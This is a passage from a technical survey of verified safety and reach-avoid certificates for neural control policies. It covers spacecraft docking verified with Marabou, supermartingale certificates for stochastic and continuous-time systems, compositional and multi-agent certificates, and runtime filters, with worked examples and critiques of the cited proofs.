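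Statistical guarantees are stronger than training alone but weaker than proof. *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) describes methods that guarantee, with high confidence, that the conditions hold everywhere except in a small region. The region shrinks as the number of samples grows, but there is no guarantee inside it. Other methods test the system's behaviour instead of the conditions. According to *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026), simulated runs can show that a learned policy stays safe for a fixed time with high probability, even if its certificate is imperfect.

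A complete verifier leaves no such region. Mandal and colleagues use Marabou, which checks networks built from the ReLU function, max{0, y}. Each neuron either outputs zero or passes its input on unchanged, so the network is made of linear pieces. Marabou searches these pieces for a violation. This problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

In the spacecraft study, the policy has two layers of 20 neurons and the certificate has two layers of 30. The decrease condition involves the policy once and the certificate twice, at x and at x′, for a total of 160 neurons. These can be on or off in up to 2¹⁶⁰, or about 10⁴⁸, combinations, most of which Marabou rules out without listing them. Proving arrival without a certificate would mean following the policy through every step of a run. A run of just 50 steps would need 50 copies of the policy, with 2,000 neurons in total.

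### Docking a spacecraft

The 2024 study concerns a 12-kilogram spacecraft that has to dock with another in two dimensions. Its state consists of two coordinates and two velocities relative to the other craft, and its thrusters push with up to 1 newton in each direction. The model of the orbital motion is linear, which suits Marabou.

The target is a square with sides of 0.7 metres around the other craft. The speed limit is 0.2 metres per second plus about 0.002 for every metre of distance from it, so the limit is about 0.22 at 10 metres. A state is unsafe if the craft exceeds this limit or is too far away. The limit involves square roots, which Marabou cannot handle, so Mandal and colleagues replace it with slightly stricter linear limits.

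Before any verification, they trained policies of seven sizes by reinforcement learning and simulated each one 4,000 times. Six of the seven docked in 99% or 100% of runs, but their safety rates were 5%, 11%, 30%, 92%, 100% and 100%. The smallest policy, with two layers of four neurons, was always safe but docked in only 10% of runs. Larger policies tended to be safer, but not consistently.

They also made the policy easier to verify. In *Safe and Reliable Training of Learning-Based Aerospace Controllers* (Mandal, Amir and colleagues, 2024), a companion paper, they describe four changes to the original benchmark:

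- They cut the starting distance from 150 metres to 5 and trained with a smaller docking zone than the one to be verified.
- They removed the current speed and the speed limit from the policy's inputs, which made erratic paths less likely.
- They rewarded reductions in the sum of the horizontal and vertical distances instead of the straight-line distance.
- They reduced each layer from 256 neurons to 20 and switched to ReLU.

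The companion paper proves that the craft reaches its goal, but not that it stays safe. It uses k-induction, which checks a claim over k consecutive steps from an arbitrary state. Other approaches failed, including one that divided the state space into cells and drew an arrow from one cell to another wherever the craft could move from some state in the first to a state in the second. If the arrows had formed no loops, every run would have had to reach the goal, but loops appeared even with small cells, mainly where the craft was almost at rest.

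### Filtered certificates

For the full reach-avoid guarantee, Mandal and colleagues ran the learner-verifier loop with a 12-hour limit. After each failed check, they added both the counterexample and nearby states to the training data, so that the network would not memorise a single point. The decrease condition was much harder to satisfy than the starting condition, so they gave it ten times the weight.

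Plain certificates hardly worked, which led to the use of filtering. A filtered certificate uses the network only outside the target and the unsafe set. Its value is fixed at −10 inside the target and at 1.2, which is above α, at unsafe states. The unsafe-set condition therefore holds without training or checking. The fixed low value in the target also helps the certificate decrease on the last step before arrival. Without it, an untrained network may give some target states high values, so that the certificate's value rises when the system enters the target.

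The next table compares the two kinds over five runs each. For a region [−a, a], the craft starts at rest with both coordinates between −a and a metres. The times are averages over successful runs.

| Starting region | Plain | Filtered |
|---|---|---|
| [−1, 1] | 1 of 5, 3.0 hours | 5 of 5, 1.4 hours |
| [−2, 2] | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5, 1.9 hours |
| [−3, 3] | 0 of 5 | 2 of 5, 1.8 hours |
| [−4, 4] | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
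| [−5, 5] | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

Mandal and colleagues implemented the plain certificates themselves, following the method of Edwards and colleagues, and used the same verifier, so filtering is the likely reason for the difference. The comparison does not show that plain certificates would fail with larger networks or more time.

### Chained certificates

To cover larger regions, Mandal and colleagues chain several filtered certificates, each with its own policy. The innermost certificate, V₀, covers a small starting region around the target. It proves safe arrival from every state with V₀(x) ≤ β, so this sublevel set can be the target for the next certificate, V₁, which covers a larger starting region. V₂ then uses the sublevel set of V₁ as its target, and so on. The spacecraft follows one policy until it enters that policy's target, then switches to the next policy inwards. Every stage ends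 after finitely many steps, so the spacecraft docks.

The sublevel set is a better intermediate target than the inner starting region. All starting states are at rest, so the craft would have to stop to reach one. The sublevel set also contains the moving states that runs pass through on their way in.

A network trained as an outer certificate can easily satisfy the decrease condition by giving almost every state a value above β, because the condition applies only where V(x) ≤ β. Only the starting condition prevents this, so the samples need enough starting states outside the intermediate target. The verifier can help to find them.

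A chain of five certificates, for [−3, 3], [−5, 5], [−7, 7], [−9, 9] and [−11, 11], covered 13 times as much area as the best single certificate. Mandal and colleagues give the time as a little over nine hours. Their table does not make clear whether each entry includes the earlier stages, so the fastest total could be as low as 5.7 hours or as high as 14.7. All five runs of the outermost stage succeeded, but the chain depends on an innermost certificate for [−3, 3], which only two of five runs produced. The chain also extends to only 11 metres, far short of the benchmark's original 150.

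The guaranteed arrival time is still far too long to be useful, because ε is only 10⁻⁷. Part of this is avoidable, since training used a loss that required a decrease of 10⁻⁴ at the sampled states, a thousand times the decrease the verifier then checked. Even if the larger decrease held everywhere, a certificate whose values outside the target span one unit would guarantee arrival only within 10,000 steps.

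### Limits of scale

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Synthesis of Formally Verified Neural Value Function for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, report that most earlier methods for verified neural certificates worked only with fewer than four state variables. Some reached six, but training took hours and the certified sets were small. Their own work covers only safety, but the three obstacles they identify also affect reach-avoid certificates:

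- Violations become extremely sparse as the number of variables grows, yet a single one is enough to invalidate the proof.
- Retraining on counterexamples shrinks the certified set, sometimes until nothing is left, because the easiest way to repair a violation is to stop certifying that state.
- The cost of verification typically grows exponentially with the number of variables. Checking a fairly small network for a four-variable system took more than two hours in one case.

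Each run of the verifier finds only one counterexample, so Yang and colleagues add a stage before verification that uses the network's gradient to search for many at once. They also penalise the network when the certified set leaves out safe states that enter it in one step, and they train the network to have fewer linear pieces. With these changes, they verified certificates for all nine of their test tasks.

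Verifiers based on solvers such as dReal can handle dynamics that are not linear or polynomial, but *Training with Hard Constraints* notes that they slow down as variables are added and may return false counterexamples, which lead to extra rounds of training.

Another remedy is to use the verifier's bounds in training. Many verifiers compute bounds guaranteed to contain a network's output for a whole box of inputs. For example, take max{0, x} − max{0, x − 1} with x between 0 and 2. The first term lies between 0 and 2 and the second between 0 and 1, so the difference must lie between −1 and 2, although its true range is only 0 to 1. Splitting the box into smaller ones tightens the bounds. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), a tutorial, recommends including such bounds in the training loss, so that the network learns to satisfy the conditions over whole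 boxes. The resulting networks can be much easier to verify than those trained on counterexamples alone.

*Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026) still uses counterexamples but collects whole regions of them instead of single points. This gave larger certified sets in less time on all its benchmarks, including tasks where using single points had failed. It too covers only safety, and leaves systems with many state variables to future work. In *LLM2Cert* (2026), a language model replaces the learner and proposes certificates, which a solver or the proof assistant Lean checks.

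Researchers have also returned to the docking problem. *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026) uses the same orbital model, with a neural network that corrects a conventional controller. It proves that the system amplifies a change in its inputs by a factor of at most 1.23. This guarantees robustness, but not that the system stays safe or reaches its goal. *Neural Backward Reach-Avoid Tubes with MPC Supervision for High-Dimensional Systems* (2026) learns reach-avoid sets for docking with guidance from a planning algorithm. *Neural Cooperative Reach-While-Avoid Certificates for Interconnected Systems* (2026) studies certificates for systems with several interacting parts.

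## Certificates for systems with random disturbances

Wheels slip, gusts push a drone aside, and sensors misread. In such systems the state and the input no longer determine the next state. The dynamics become

xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ, π(xₜ), ωₜ),

where ωₜ is a random disturbance with a known distribution, independent from step to step.

For a system with random disturbances, a certificate that decreases on every possible step usually cannot exist. Suppose a marker starts at 2 on a line of whole numbers. At each step it moves down by one with probability 0.7 and up by one with probability 0.3. The target is 0, and every number from 10 up is unsafe. The marker can move from 2 to 3 and back again, so V(3) would have to be less than V(2) and also greater than V(2), which is impossible. No sublevel set of V can keep the marker in the safe region either, because eight upward moves in a row, which have a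 probability of about 0.007%, take it from 2 to 10.

A worst-case analysis would reject this system because of runs that almost never happen, such as alternating between 2 and 3 forever, which has probability zero. A more useful requirement is that, from every starting state, the system reaches the target safely with probability at least p.

### The reach-avoid supermartingale

Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees*, replace the guaranteed decrease with an average one. Their certificate is a continuous function V that satisfies

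- V(x) ≥ 0 at every state,
- V(x) ≤ 1 at every starting state,
- V(x) ≥ 1/(1 − p) at every unsafe state,
- E[V(f(x, π(x), ω))] ≤ V(x) − ε at every state outside the target with V(x) ≤ 1/(1 − p), for some ε > 0.

In the notation for deterministic systems, β is 1 and α is 1/(1 − p). The ratio of the two levels now matters because it sets the probability. For p = 90%, the unsafe states need values of at least 10, and for p = 99%, at least 100.

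The name comes from probability theory, where a supermartingale is a random quantity whose expected next value is never above its present value. One example is the fortune of a gambler who plays only fair or unfavourable games. If the gambler starts with 1 coin and cannot go into debt, the chance of ever holding 10 coins is at most 10%. The proof applies the same reasoning to V.

1. **Stop the process.** Follow X = V(xₜ) along a run. If the run reaches the target first, set X to 0 from then on. If it first reaches a state with V(x) ≥ α, set X to α from then on. Neither change raises X above V. Until the run stops, the expected next value of X is therefore at most X − ε, and afterwards X stays constant, so X is a supermartingale.
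2. **Show that every run stops.** X starts at 1 or less and never drops below 0, and each step before stopping lowers its expected value by at least ε. The average number of steps before stopping is therefore at most 1/ε, so the run stops with probability 1. (Žikelić and colleagues use a general theorem instead, by which every non-negative supermartingale converges.)
3. **Bound the chance of stopping at α.** If this chance is s, the average final value of X is sα. A supermartingale's average never rises, so sα ≤ 1 and s ≤ 1/α = 1 − p. This is a case of the maximal inequality for supermartingales.
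4. **Combine the steps.** With a probability of at least p, the run stops because it has reached the target. V was below α at every earlier state, so none of them was unsafe.

Step 3 uses only the value of V at the starting state, so if V(x₀) = 0.5, the chance of failure is at most half the permitted chance.

The certificate still handles safety and progress separately. Without a target and with ε = 0, steps 1 and 3 still work, and V becomes a stochastic barrier function, an older certificate which proves that, with probability at least p, the system never becomes unsafe. With a target, ε must be positive, because otherwise a robot that never leaves its dock would pass with a constant V.

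The method cannot certify a probability of exactly 1 if there is an unsafe set, because 1/(1 − p) would be infinite. Without an unsafe set, the remaining conditions describe a ranking supermartingale, the probabilistic counterpart of a ranking function. It proves that the system reaches its goal with probability 1.

### Three certificates for one random walk

For the marker on the line, a simple choice is V(x) = x/2, which equals 1 at the start and 5 at the unsafe state 10. On average, the marker moves down by 0.4, so V falls by 0.2. Setting 1/(1 − p) = 5 gives p = 80%.

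The exponential function V(x) = 2^(x−2) gives a much better bound. It also equals 1 at the start, but it equals 256 at 10. A downward move halves V and an upward move doubles it, so its expected next value is (0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 2)V = 0.95V. V therefore falls by at least 0.025 in expectation outside the target, and it certifies a probability of at least 1 − 1/256, or about 99.6%, of reaching the target safely.

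The exponential gives a slightly looser bound than necessary because it is positive at the target. Subtracting a constant and rescaling gives V(x) = (2ˣ − 1)/3, which is 0 at the target, 1 at the start and 341 at 10.

| Certificate | Certified probability | Bound on the average number of steps |
|---|---|---|
| x/2 | 80% | 5 |
| 2^(x−2) | 99.6% | 40 |
| (2ˣ − 1)/3 | 99.7% | 30 |
| True value | 99.9% | 5.0 |

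The linear certificate gives an almost exact bound on the time and a poor one on safety, while the two exponential certificates do the reverse. All three describe the same system, so a low certified probability may result more from the choice of V than from the actual risk.

The base b of the exponential can be any number between 1 and 7/3. At b = 7/3, the expected next value of bˣ equals its present value, so the expected decrease is zero. As b approaches 7/3 from below, the probability that (bˣ − 1)/(b² − 1) certifies approaches the true probability.

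### Checking an average on a grid

For a neural policy and a neural certificate, nobody can write down the expected next value of V as a formula. Žikelić and colleagues therefore check a stricter condition at the points of a grid. Let L_V, L_f and L_π be Lipschitz constants, which limit how strongly V, the dynamics and the policy react to a change in their inputs. If every state lies within a distance τ of a grid point, then between a state and its grid point

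- V changes by at most L_V·τ,
- the input changes by at most L_π·τ, so the next state changes by at most L_f(1 + L_π)τ,
- the expected next value of V changes by at most L_V·L_f(1 + L_π)τ.

The sum of the first and last amounts is Kτ, with K = L_V(L_f(L_π + 1) + 1). If V falls by more than Kτ on average at every relevant grid point, it also falls on average at every relevant state in between. For example, if L_V = 5 and L_f = L_π = 1, then K = 15. If the average decrease at the grid points is 0.02, τ must then be below about 0.0013.

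To bound the average at a grid point, the verifier divides the possible disturbances into intervals, computes an upper bound on V for each, and averages these bounds, weighted by the probability of each interval. This works if the disturbance is bounded or consists of independent components. The starting and unsafe-set conditions do not involve an average, so bounds on V over whole grid cells are enough to check them.

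The rest of the method is a learner-verifier loop that starts from a policy trained by ordinary reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 in the target and −1 in the unsafe set. The grid becomes finer after each failed check. The training also penalises large Lipschitz constants, because small ones allow a coarser grid.

Žikelić and colleagues tested the method on a linear system with two state variables and limited inputs, an inverted pendulum with noise, and a task in which an agent must pass two obstacles. Both networks had two layers of 128 neurons, and each run had a three-hour limit. For comparison, they trained a certificate only for reaching the goal, rescaled it, and calculated the safety probability from its lowest value on the unsafe set.

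| Task | Safety treated afterwards | Reach-avoid supermartingale |
|---|---|---|
| Linear system | 83.4% | 93.3% |
| Inverted pendulum | 47.9% | 92.1% |
| Collision avoidance | Failed | 90.4% |

A function trained only to fall towards the target need not be high on the unsafe set. In the marker example, x/2 is a valid proof of arrival but a weak proof of safety. The table supports training for both requirements together, though each figure is only the highest probability the loop proved in the time allowed.

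A second test started from worse policies, trained with 20 rounds of reinforcement learning instead of 100. With the policy fixed, the loop found no certificate for any of the three tasks. When it could also change the policy, it certified 96.7% for the linear system and 80.9% for collision avoidance, but still failed on the pendulum. The loop can therefore repair a policy, but only one that is already fairly good. The 96.7% is higher than the result from the better starting policy, which shows how much these figures depend on how a particular search goes.

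### Multiplicative and logarithmic variants

The exponential certificate for the marker loses 5% of its value per step on average, wherever the marker is. Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees*, turn this into a general condition. A multiplicative certificate has to satisfy

E[V(next state)] ≤ qV(x)

for some factor q below 1, at the same states as before, and V must stay above some positive number outside the target.

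The same functions qualify under both definitions. If V falls by ε on average and is at most α, it falls on average by at least the fraction ε/α of its value, so q = 1 − ε/α works. Conversely, if V shrinks on average by the factor q and is at least δ outside the target, it falls on average by at least (1 − q)δ there.

The multiplicative form gives a better bound. The quantity V(xₜ)/qᵗ is still a supermartingale until the run stops. If the system needs at least n steps to become unsafe, this quantity is at least α/qⁿ when the system becomes unsafe. The chance of failure is therefore at most qⁿ/α instead of 1/α. The marker needs eight steps to reach 10, and 0.95⁸ is about 0.66, so the certificate 2^(x−2) proves 99.74% instead of 99.61%.

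Žikelić and colleagues compute n from L_V, the Lipschitz constant of V. V has to rise by at least α − 1, and it rises by at most L_V·Δ per step if no step is longer than Δ, so n is (α − 1)/(L_V·Δ), rounded down. This bound is very loose for the marker. The exponential is steepest between 9 and 10, where it rises by 128, so the formula gives only n = 1.

They illustrate the gain with q = 0.99, L_V = 5 and Δ = 0.1, values based on a robot that moves between nine rooms. For α = 100, the certified probability rises from 99% to 99.87%. However, the rooms form a square with sides of 3, so no two points are more than 6 apart, even when distance is measured as horizontal plus vertical distance. A function with L_V = 5 therefore cannot rise by more than 30, which limits α to 31. With α = 31, n is 60 and the bound on the chance of failure is multiplied by 0.99⁶⁰, or about 0.55. In a bounded space,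 the number of steps needed to reach the unsafe set limits the improvement.

Certifying a high probability also makes V steep. For 99.9999%, V has to rise from 1 to a million between the starting set and the unsafe set. Near the start V is at most about 1, so it can decrease by at most about 1 there, while the margin Kτ grows with V's steepest slope. The grid spacing therefore has to shrink roughly in proportion to 1 − p.

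A logarithmic certificate avoids this by representing W = ln V. Its conditions are W ≤ 0 at the start, W ≥ ln(1/(1 − p)) on the unsafe set, and

ln E[e^W(next state)] ≤ W(x) − ε

at the relevant states outside the target. W also needs a lower bound there. Then e^W is a multiplicative certificate with q = e^(−ε). Going from 99% to 99.9999% raises the required value of V from 100 to a million, but that of W only from 4.6 to 13.8. The left-hand side changes no faster than W itself does at the next states, so the grid argument works with the Lipschitz constant of W in place of L_V.

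The condition must average e^W, not W. For the marker, W(x) = x − 2 falls by 0.4 per step on average and equals 8 at the unsafe state. If that were enough, it would prove a success probability of at least 1 − e⁻⁸, or 99.97%, which is above the true value of 99.91%. The correct condition fails for this W because e^W grows on average by a factor of 0.7e⁻¹ + 0.3e, or about 1.07, per step.

### Continuous time

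Physical systems do not move in steps, and a certificate for a discretised model proves nothing about the original. In continuous time, a stochastic differential equation describes the motion:

dX = f(X)dt + g(X)dB.

The drift f is the usual rate of change under the policy. B is Brownian motion, a continuous random path whose changes over separate intervals are independent, and g sets how strongly it disturbs the state. The average rate of change of V is the generator, which for one state variable is

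GV = f·V′ + ½g²·V″.

The second term appears only when there is noise, and it can reverse the result. *Neural Continuous-Time Supermartingale Certificates* (Neustroev, Giacobbe and Lukina, 2025) gives the example dX = 0.4X dt + σX dB. Without noise, the state grows exponentially. When σ is above about 0.89, the noise makes almost every run converge to zero.

For σ = 1, V = x fails as a certificate because its average grows at the rate 0.4x. Most runs shrink, but a few grow so large that they raise the average. V = x^0.1 gives these runs less weight, and GV = 0.04x^0.1 − 0.045x^0.1 is negative. Suppose the state starts at 2, the target is x ≤ 1 and everything from 10 upwards is unsafe. This V rises only by a factor of 5^0.1 between the start and the unsafe set, so it certifies only a 15% probability of reaching the target safely, while the true probability is about 75%. Subtracting 0.99 from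 V, and smoothing it inside the target to keep it non-negative, raises the certified probability to 70%.

Neustroev and colleagues require V ≤ β at the start, V ≥ α on the unsafe set, and GV ≤ −ζ outside the target wherever V ≤ α, for some ζ > 0. ζ may shrink over time if its total over all time is infinite. The probability of safe arrival is then at least 1 − β/α, by the same argument as in discrete time. V must be twice differentiable, which rules out ReLU networks. The verifier divides the state space into boxes, bounds V and GV on each, and splits any box where the bound on GV is not negative.

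Their formula for GV leaves out mixed second derivatives, so it is correct only if the noise in different state variables is uncorrelated, as it is in both their examples. The proof also assumes that the system stays inside the bounded region the verifier covers.

The first example is a pendulum that a neural controller has to swing up from near its lowest point, with random disturbances to its angular velocity. The second has two state variables, a rotating drift towards the origin, and noise proportional to the state. Each system had to reach its goal safely with 90% probability and stay there afterwards with 90% probability. Over five runs on a laptop, the pendulum needed about 3 checks per run, averaging 15 seconds each, and the second system needed about 11, averaging 21 seconds each.

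The argument that the system stays in the target has a gap. Neustroev and colleagues choose two levels c < d so that the states with V ≤ d lie in the target, and GV ≤ −ζ in the target wherever V ≥ c. They conclude that once the system reaches V ≤ c, it stays in the target forever with probability at least 1 − c/d. Take dX = −X dt + dB with the target |x| ≤ 10 and V = x², so that GV = 1 − 2x². The levels c = 1 and d = 100 satisfy the conditions, which would imply a 99% chance of staying forever. But this process eventually leaves every bounded interval with probability 1. The 1% only bounds the chance of escape during a single excursion above c. The conditions don't prevent V from rising again after it falls below c, so the excursions keep recurring, each with a new chance of escape.

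The argument would work if V also never rose on average where it is below c, which is possible when the noise vanishes at the resting point. The pendulum's noise is constant, so its 90% guarantee cannot hold for all time. The certificate for safe arrival is unaffected.

### Training on bounds

*Training with Hard Constraints* uses the reach-avoid part of these conditions and closes two of the gaps. Its generator includes the mixed derivatives, and it treats the region's boundary as unsafe, so any run that leaves the region counts as unsafe.

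The larger change is in the training loss, which uses the verifier's bounds on V and GV. This loss adds up the worst violation that the bounds allow in each cell of a partition. If it reaches zero, the conditions hold at every state, and the network is a certificate without any further check. A network that satisfies all the conditions strictly has zero loss on a fine enough partition, but training may never find such a network.

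The program limits the number of cells by splitting only those with the largest violations and merging neighbours that satisfy the conditions by a wide margin. The next table compares the program with the method of Neustroev and colleagues, without the staying part. All certificates prove a probability of 95%, and the figures are averages over five runs. The systems listed below the pendulum are versions of the system with noise proportional to the state.

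| System | State variables | Check after training | Training on bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 129 s, 49,306 cells | 423 s, 9,227 cells |
| Proportional noise | 2 | 54 s, 92,911 cells | 14 s, 607 cells |
| Proportional noise | 3 | Out of memory | 11 minutes, 7,319 cells |
| Proportional noise | 4 | – | 71 minutes, 61,228 cells |
| Proportional noise | 5 | – | 32 hours, 342,208 cells |

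Training on bounds needed far fewer cells, but it was slower on the pendulum. Going from four to five variables multiplied the time by 27. These systems are also fairly easy, because their controller pulls the state strongly towards the origin. Not counting the rim, the unsafe box fills a tenth of the region with two variables and a ten-thousandth with five.

The same loss can train a policy together with its certificate, because GV depends on the policy through the drift. This produced 95% certificates for four systems with two or three variables. The hardest was a model of NASA's XV-15, an aircraft with tilting rotors, which has to more than double its airspeed while lowering its rotors from about 60 to 30 degrees. Training took 23 hours. Every simulated run of all four systems succeeded.

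For systems with more variables, the paper gives only a statistical guarantee. It fixes every layer of a trained network except the last. Because the conditions are linear in the last layer, a linear program over randomly sampled states can find it. The number of samples needed does not depend on the number of state variables. For a system with ten variables and a million samples, this took 94 seconds and gave a nominal probability of 99.9994%. With near-certain confidence, at most 0.013% of states drawn in the same way violate a condition, but the 99.9994% is proven only if no state does. Without the new last layer, the trained networks violated a condition at some sampled state in every test.

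### Certificates that change with time

The certificates so far ignore the clock, so they give no probability of arriving before a deadline. Mazouz and colleagues use a function R(x, k) of the state and the number k of steps left, for discrete time. It is high where success is likely. In its simplest form, it satisfies

- R(x, k) ≥ 0 at every state,
- R(x, k) ≤ 1 in the target,
- R(x, k) ≤ 0 on the unsafe set,
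- R(x, 0) ≤ 0 at all other states, because time has run out,
- R(x, k) ≤ E[R(next state, k − 1)] at all other states if k ≥ 1.

Induction on k shows that R(x, k) never exceeds the true probability of arriving safely within k steps. For the marker, the highest possible R equals that probability. From position 2, it is 49% with two steps left and 91% with ten.

Mazouz and colleagues use sums of squares to search for polynomials R. The average over the noise then depends only on quantities such as the noise's mean and variance, so the program can include it exactly, without a grid. But a polynomial that is non-negative everywhere and at most 0 on the unsafe set must be zero on that set, and a polynomial that is zero on a whole region is zero everywhere. The method therefore allows R to exceed its limits by aₖ in the target, on the unsafe set and when time runs out, and allows a further error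 bₖ in the last condition. With a deadline N, the guarantee is the lowest value of R(x, N) over the starting states, minus both a_N and the sum of all bₖ.

This takes up to (N + 1)³ times as much computing time as a single polynomial of the same degree, because all N + 1 polynomials belong to one program. For 20 steps, that is up to 9,261 times as much. But each polynomial can be simpler. Mazouz and colleagues found in their benchmarks on linear and nonlinear systems that several polynomials of low degree often offered a good balance between accuracy and computing time.

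They also propose a convex program that finds a polynomial policy together with the certificate. But the program's central condition, as stated, takes the minimum over all permitted inputs, so the last inequality must hold for the worst input. A designer needs it to hold only for the input that the policy chooses.

A simpler version uses one function R(x) for all times. It drops the condition for k = 0 and requires only R(x) ≤ E[R(next state)] + b. This is supposed to guarantee a success probability of at least the lowest starting value of R minus a and Nb, or minus a alone without a deadline if b = 0. However, these conditions do not require any progress toward the target. If a robot never moves, R(x) equals its expected next value at every state, so R can be 1 at the start and 0 on the unsafe set, with a = b = 0. The conditions would then guarantee arrival with probability 1 for a robot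 that never leaves its dock. The induction fails at its first step, because a robot outside the target with no time left cannot succeed, however large R is. Requiring R to rise by at least some ε > 0 on average outside the target fixes this and makes 1 − R a rescaled reach-avoid supermartingale.

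## Joining certificates and enforcing them while the system runs

A delivery robot may have to cross a lobby, take a lift and find a ward. A single certificate for the whole trip can be too hard to find, so designers certify each stage separately and join the certificates, as with the chained spacecraft certificates. Each stage's target set must lie inside the region from which the next certificate proves safe arrival. Each certificate must also treat everything the task forbids during its stage as unsafe. The whole run is then safe, and its time limit is the sum of the stages' limits.

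In random systems, the stages' success probabilities multiply. If each of five stages succeeds with probability at least 95%, the whole task succeeds with probability at least 0.95⁵, or about 77.4%. To guarantee 95% overall, each stage must succeed with probability of about 99.0%. Each certificate's required value on the unsafe set then rises from 20 to about 98.

This multiplication is valid only if the next stage's 95% success probability holds from every state in the handover region, where one policy takes over from another. An average of 95% over the region is not enough. If the next policy always succeeds from 95% of the handover states and always fails from the rest, the robot might arrive at one of the failing states every time, and the task would always fail.

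A smaller handover region makes the next stage easier to certify but the previous one harder, because the previous policy has to reach a smaller region. With reach-avoid supermartingales, for example, shrinking the region from V(x) ≤ 1 to V(x) ≤ 0.5 halves the bound on the next stage's probability of failure.

### A policy for every stage

In their 2023 paper on compositional policies, Žikelić and colleagues automate the division into stages and the accounting. The designer writes the task in SPECTRL, a small language for describing tasks such as reaching a state with a given property, keeping a property true throughout, doing one task after another, and doing at least one of two tasks. For example, the robot may have to collect medicine and then visit either of two wards, while staying out of the operating theatres.

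The method turns this task into a graph without loops. Each vertex is a region of states, and each edge is a reach-avoid task that leads from one region to another under its own safety rule. If the whole task must succeed with probability p, the method works as follows:

1. Give the starting vertex the probability 1, and order the other vertices so that every edge leads forwards.
2. At each vertex in turn, consider the incoming edges whose source has a recorded probability of at least p.
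3. For each of these edges, train a policy together with a reach-avoid supermartingale. Use binary search to find the highest probability that the learner-verifier loop can prove.
4. Multiply this by the source's recorded probability, and record the best product at the vertex.
5. If the final vertex has a probability of at least p, trace the best path back to the start and follow its edge policies in order.

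Step 2 saves work because the products can only shrink along a path, so a vertex whose product is already below p cannot be part of a solution. The route is chosen before the run, so the controller does not change it if a disturbance makes another one better.

Žikelić and colleagues tested the method on a square of nine rooms, where random noise disturbs every step. The agent must get from the bottom left room to the top right one without touching a wall. A single policy for the whole trip sometimes hit walls, and the loop produced no guarantee for it before time ran out. The compositional method found a path with three edges, whose certified probabilities were 72.3%, 61.5% and 74.5%. Multiplied together, these guarantee only about a 33% chance of success for the whole trip. None of the simulated runs they show touched a wall, which suggests that the true probability is higher.

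More stages do not always give a better guarantee. A single edge from the bottom left room to the bottom right one gave a guarantee of 57.7%, while two edges through the room between them gave 0.751 × 0.714, or 53.6%. No verified edge led from the bottom right room to the goal, so a designer who had split the task by hand along that simple route would have failed.

### Agents that share the work

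A fleet of vehicles needs certificates that work side by side. One certificate for 300 vehicles, each with a position and a speed, would have 600 inputs, far too many for current verifiers. *Neural Cooperative Reach-While-Avoid Certificates for Interconnected Systems* gives each agent i its own Lyapunov function Vᵢ and its own barrier function hᵢ, with hᵢ ≥ 0 at safe states. Under its trained policy, each agent has to satisfy

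- V̇ᵢ ≤ λᵢᵢVᵢ + the sum of λᵢⱼVⱼ over its current neighbours j,
- ḣᵢ ≥ μᵢᵢhᵢ + the sum of μᵢⱼhⱼ over its current neighbours j,

where all the constants λᵢⱼ and μᵢⱼ that link different agents are at least zero. An agent's Vᵢ may therefore rise for a while if its neighbours are still far from their goals.

The local conditions alone don't prove convergence. Suppose two agents satisfy V̇₁ ≤ −2V₁ + V₂ and V̇₂ ≤ −2V₂ + V₁. The sum V₁ + V₂ then falls at a rate of at least V₁ + V₂, so both agents converge. If each agent's influence on the other were 3 instead of 1, the sum could grow without limit. The method therefore also requires every eigenvalue of the matrix of the λᵢⱼ to have a negative real part. Some weighted sum of all the Vᵢ then falls exponentially, and every agent reaches its goal region and stays there.

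Safety does not need the eigenvalue condition. If all the hᵢ start at zero or above, none of them can become negative, because when one reaches zero, the others are still at least zero and so its rate of change is at least zero. This argument assumes that hᵢ changes smoothly. A neighbour that comes into communication range adds its state to the inputs of hᵢ, which could make hᵢ jump.

Training and verification took about 37 minutes for a platoon of three vehicles and two hours for six, and exceeded the time limit for 30. The paper therefore reuses the three-vehicle certificates in a platoon of 300. But its theorem on reuse, as printed, requires every agent in the new system to correspond to a different agent in the old one, so it covers only systems of the same size or smaller.

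A separate argument can close this gap when each vehicle's condition involves only itself and the vehicle ahead. The matrix is then triangular, so its eigenvalues are its diagonal entries λᵢᵢ. If these are all negative, the matrix condition holds for a platoon of any length.

In simulation, the cooperative controller had an average time to collision of 27.9, compared with 24.0 for a controller whose certificates ignored the other agents. The original controller, which had no certificate, nearly matched it at 27.4 and followed the desired speed more closely than the cooperative controller did.

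### Filters that preserve progress

A certificate can also supervise a controller that nobody has verified. A planner, a neural network or a human driver proposes an input, and a filter checks it before the system acts. A filter for safety alone works with a barrier function B:

1. Take the proposed input u and predict the next state f(x, u).
2. Accept u if B(f(x, u)) ≤ β.
3. Otherwise, replace u with an input that satisfies this test.

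A filter that preserves progress changes only the test. It accepts u if

V(x) − V(f(x, u)) ≥ ε,

and otherwise it applies the input π(x) of the policy that V certifies. Every step until arrival then lowers V by at least ε, whoever chose the input. The earlier proof still applies, including its time limit. Unlike a rollout, the test needs only one predicted step.

In the five-cell corridor, let V be the number of steps remaining, with V = 4 in the unsafe cell 4, and let ε = 1. The robot starts in cell 2, and a faulty planner always proposes moving right. The safety filter replaces unsafe inputs with "stay".

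| Step | Safety filter | Progress filter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Accepts; robot moves to cell 3 | Rejects, because V would rise to 3; robot moves to cell 1 |
| 2 | Rejects, because cell 4 is unsafe; robot stays in cell 3 | Rejects, because V would rise to 2; robot reaches the target |
| 3 and later | Rejects; robot stays in cell 3 | – |

The safety filter keeps the robot safe, but the robot never reaches its goal, much like the point robot that stands still behind the disc. If the planner proposed "stay" at every step, the filter would never intervene.

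The filter guarantees progress but also rejects harmless detours and pauses. It can allow some of them by enforcing a schedule instead. The proof requires only V(xₖ) ≤ β − kε at each step k before arrival, so the filter can accept any input that keeps the next state within this limit. As long as the robot is within the limit, the certified policy can keep it on schedule. With β = 3, a robot that starts in cell 2 is one step ahead of schedule, so it can stay there for one step and still arrive by step 3.

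### Systems that act only on contact

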